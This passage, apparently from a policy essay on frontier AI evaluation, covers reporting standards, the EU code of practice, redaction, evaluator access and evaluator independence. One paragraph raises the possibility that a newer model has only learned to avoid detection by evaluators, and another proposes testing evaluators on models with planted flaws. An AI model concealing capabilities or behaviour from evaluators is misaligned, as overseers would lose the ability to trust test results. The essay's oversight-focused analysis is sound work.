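| STREAM | A sample question, the score that would have changed the conclusion, who the experts were, and which safeguards were on |

The missing margin of error matters little, because it would give a range of about 34% to 48%, which is still below the experts' average. The refusals matter far more, because the model got 82 of the 160 questions it attempted right, or 51%, and without safeguards it could have scored anywhere from 41% to 61% on the full set. The developer therefore has no good evidence that the model knows less than the experts do.

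The developer could meet STREAM's requirement on this point by adding a sentence about the safeguards. The test would be just as unreliable, but readers could see why. McCaslin and colleagues say STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation. Appendix 3 of the EU's code would require the developer to run the test again without the safeguards. But the full results would go to the AI Office, and the public might get only a summary, which could leave outside researchers unable to check the work.

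None of the four documents sets a pass mark. STREAM asks developers to state one, and the EU's code has each company define the levels of risk it considers acceptable. If this developer had said beforehand that it would consider any score under 60% reassuring, it could have reported its test perfectly and still drawn a poor conclusion from it.

### Whether it is too early for firm rules

Apollo Research argued in *We need a Science of Evals* (2024) that AI evaluation needs more rigorous methods before people can put much weight on its results. Anyone who agrees has reason to be wary of firm rules, since a rule can require everyone to use a method that later turns out to be bad.

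Much of what has happened since supports that worry. If a regulator had fixed the token budget for the UK institute's 20-hour simulated attack at 10 million, a reasonable figure not long ago, every model would have passed because none would have completed the attack. Developers could then have cited an official result, which might have been worse than having none. Even NIST says that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

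The argument for acting now is that companies already base releases on these tests. Without rules, each company chooses its own methods and decides how much to disclose. McCaslin and colleagues point to industries where that went badly. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. They don't accuse AI developers of anything similar. They also argue, more practically, that staff write model reports in a hurry, so an agreed template would save time and prevent mistakes.

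They also cite medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines list what researchers should report about a clinical trial. The comparison works well as an argument for reporting rules. Researchers didn't need to know which drugs worked before agreeing that a trial report should state how many patients took part. Similarly, a rule that developers must report the number of runs, the safeguards in use and the margin of error will not become harmful when models improve. The comparison is a much weaker argument for fixing tasks, budgets or pass marks, which can go out of date within months.

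To avoid this problem, the EU's code requires "state of the art" methods without listing them. The requirement rises as methods improve, but a company can't be sure in advance that its methods will comply. The code defines best practice as whatever the providers of the most capable models accept as best at the time, so these providers help set the standard that applies to them. The state of the art has to go beyond best practice, but the code's glossary gives no test for how far.

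The code's clearest number, 20 business days, is also the one most likely to annoy companies, because it can be longer than the entire time between finishing a model and releasing it. Small companies may have a stronger complaint, because they have to pay for much the same work out of a much smaller income. The code lets them ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, which partly solves the problem.

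Rules about reporting and record-keeping seem ready to become binding, but any rule that fixes a particular test should have an expiry date. Researchers could check whether a testing rule is ready by having five teams independently apply it to the same ten models, including some known to have the dangerous capability. If the teams disagreed on four of the models, the rule would be too vague to enforce. If they agreed but missed most of the dangerous models, the rule would be clear enough but wrong. The researchers would need to repeat the exercise with newer models, because a rule that works this year may not work next year.

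### How much to publish

The case for publishing methods is that nobody can check a test without knowing what it was. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory procedures. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-answer ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, but o3's score could no longer be compared with published scores on the original version. Readers need to know exactly what changed to interpret o3's score.

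Publishing transcripts can reveal problems that an overall score doesn't show. Princeton researchers examined what agents did in a benchmark that simulates a customer-service job and found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Publishing the questions and answers also lets outsiders find errors in the answer key. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from the same benchmark, nearly all the agents looked better at judging when they would fail. Some had been confident and right, but the faulty key had marked them wrong.

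The objections to publishing depend on what the information is. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, but this problem is temporary, because evaluators can publish a test when they retire it. A detailed account of how a model helped someone past the hardest step in making a virus could be dangerous for decades. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the public report.

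This is probably the best available arrangement for weapons, but the public still has to trust that the independent body saw everything relevant, understood it and was free to object. A statement that experts "reviewed the evaluation" would give little reason for that trust. A more useful statement would list what the experts had seen, what they had asked for and not received, and which of the developer's conclusions they accepted.

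METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, is a harder case. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

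That reason deserves to be taken seriously. If AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing a guide to how one company sped up its research could make matters worse. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so the company had a financial interest in a decision it made on safety grounds. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. They also can't check the twofold estimate against the best evidence for it, so they have to rely on METR's judgment, though that is still much better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

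Governments also keep secrets about testing. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see documents about the US administration's voluntary framework for testing AI models. The two sides reached an agreement in September 2026, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of these documents may contain details that would help an attacker, but withholding the framework itself makes it hard for anyone to judge whether companies that follow it are doing enough.

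An experiment could show how much a redaction matters. It would need qualified reviewers whom the developer hadn't chosen. Twenty would read the redacted version of an assessment, and another 20 would read the full version under a confidentiality agreement. If both groups estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with similar confidence, the public version would be good enough for most purposes. If the reviewers who read the full version estimated that it had tripled, or thought the evidence was too weak for any estimate, the redactions would be hiding something the public needs to know.

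Specialists could test the danger of publishing a methods section in much the same way, by asking beforehand whether a capable but untrained person would learn anything from it that isn't already easy to find. A developer that withheld details after such a check would have a better case than one that only said the details were sensitive.

### How much outside evaluators should see

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, information about it and enough time. A shortage of any one can spoil the work. The firm in the imagined report had only the public version, so refusals could have hidden the model's knowledge. If the firm had been given a version without safeguards but no information about the training data, it couldn't have told whether that data included the test questions. If it had been given both but only three days, it might have spent all three getting its harness to work.

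More access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a danger, but each additional person who can reach a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Small evaluation organisations may also lack the secure computers and specialist staff needed to use deep access. Companies can reduce the security risk by having evaluators work on the company's premises or machines, though this makes the evaluators more dependent on the company.

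Under the EU's code, evaluators should get "adequate" access, which can include the model's internal activity and its written reasoning "as appropriate". People could easily disagree about what this wording requires. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more definite scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest covers audits of a system over a limited time, and the highest requires continuous checking that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditors. These labels would show readers when two "independent reviews" were very different, but evidence is still needed that higher levels find more problems.

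In September 2026, Apollo Research argued for embedding outside evaluators within AI companies. An evaluator inside a company could watch a model during training and see incidents that never reach a public report. This would help most with questions that pre-release tests can't answer well. For example, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR raised the question of whether a later model with a cleaner record has improved or has only learned to avoid detection.

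METR had that kind of access to Anthropic, and said in a separate review that the company's August risk report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. An evaluator with only the public models could have measured their scores, but would have struggled to tell how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, Anthropic controlled both what METR could see and what it could publish, which is a weakness of the arrangement.

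### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator who works closely with a company for months may start to share its assumptions or avoid saying things that would end the relationship. The EU's code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. A firm that gets 80% of its income from one developer would fail this test. A firm with ten clients of equal size is a less clear case. Losing one would cost it only a tenth of its income, but all ten might avoid it if it gained a reputation for harsh reports.

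Freedom to publish matters as much as money, and OpenAI's terms have restricted it for confidential tests. The EU's code protects it when outsiders test models already in use. Companies that sign the code must give enough outside evaluators free access and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. They must normally let evaluators publish within 30 business days, though the delay can be longer if a finding would create a serious risk. The code also forbids companies from storing or studying what evaluators type during an outside test without permission, so a company can't secretly train its model on the test.

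Even with these protections, developers still choose their own evaluators. A developer that wants an easy review can follow every rule and still pick the firm it expects to be least demanding. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Developers might reasonably object that an assigned firm could lack the right expertise or be working for a competitor. The regulator could address this by letting each developer reject a firm for a stated reason. But governments would need enough expertise to run such a system, and they can have their own interests, especially when they are also the developers' customers.

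Researchers could measure the value of access by using models with planted flaws. Suppose evaluators examine ten such models through the public interface and find the flaw in three, then examine ten similar ones with full access and find it in eight. That would favor deeper access, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if access had no effect. With 20 models in each group and the same success rates, that chance would be less than 1%. If full access made little difference, companies would have a good argument for not taking the security risk of granting it.

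Testing whether evaluators' independence affects their findings would require a different experiment. Several developers could each have one of their models examined by two firms, one they chose and one assigned at random, with the same access, time and pay. If the chosen firms regularly reported fewer or milder problems, how the firms were selected would be distorting the results. The researchers would have to check the disputed findings, because the assigned firms might be raising more false alarms rather than catching more real problems. Developers would also have to agree in advance to let both reports be published.
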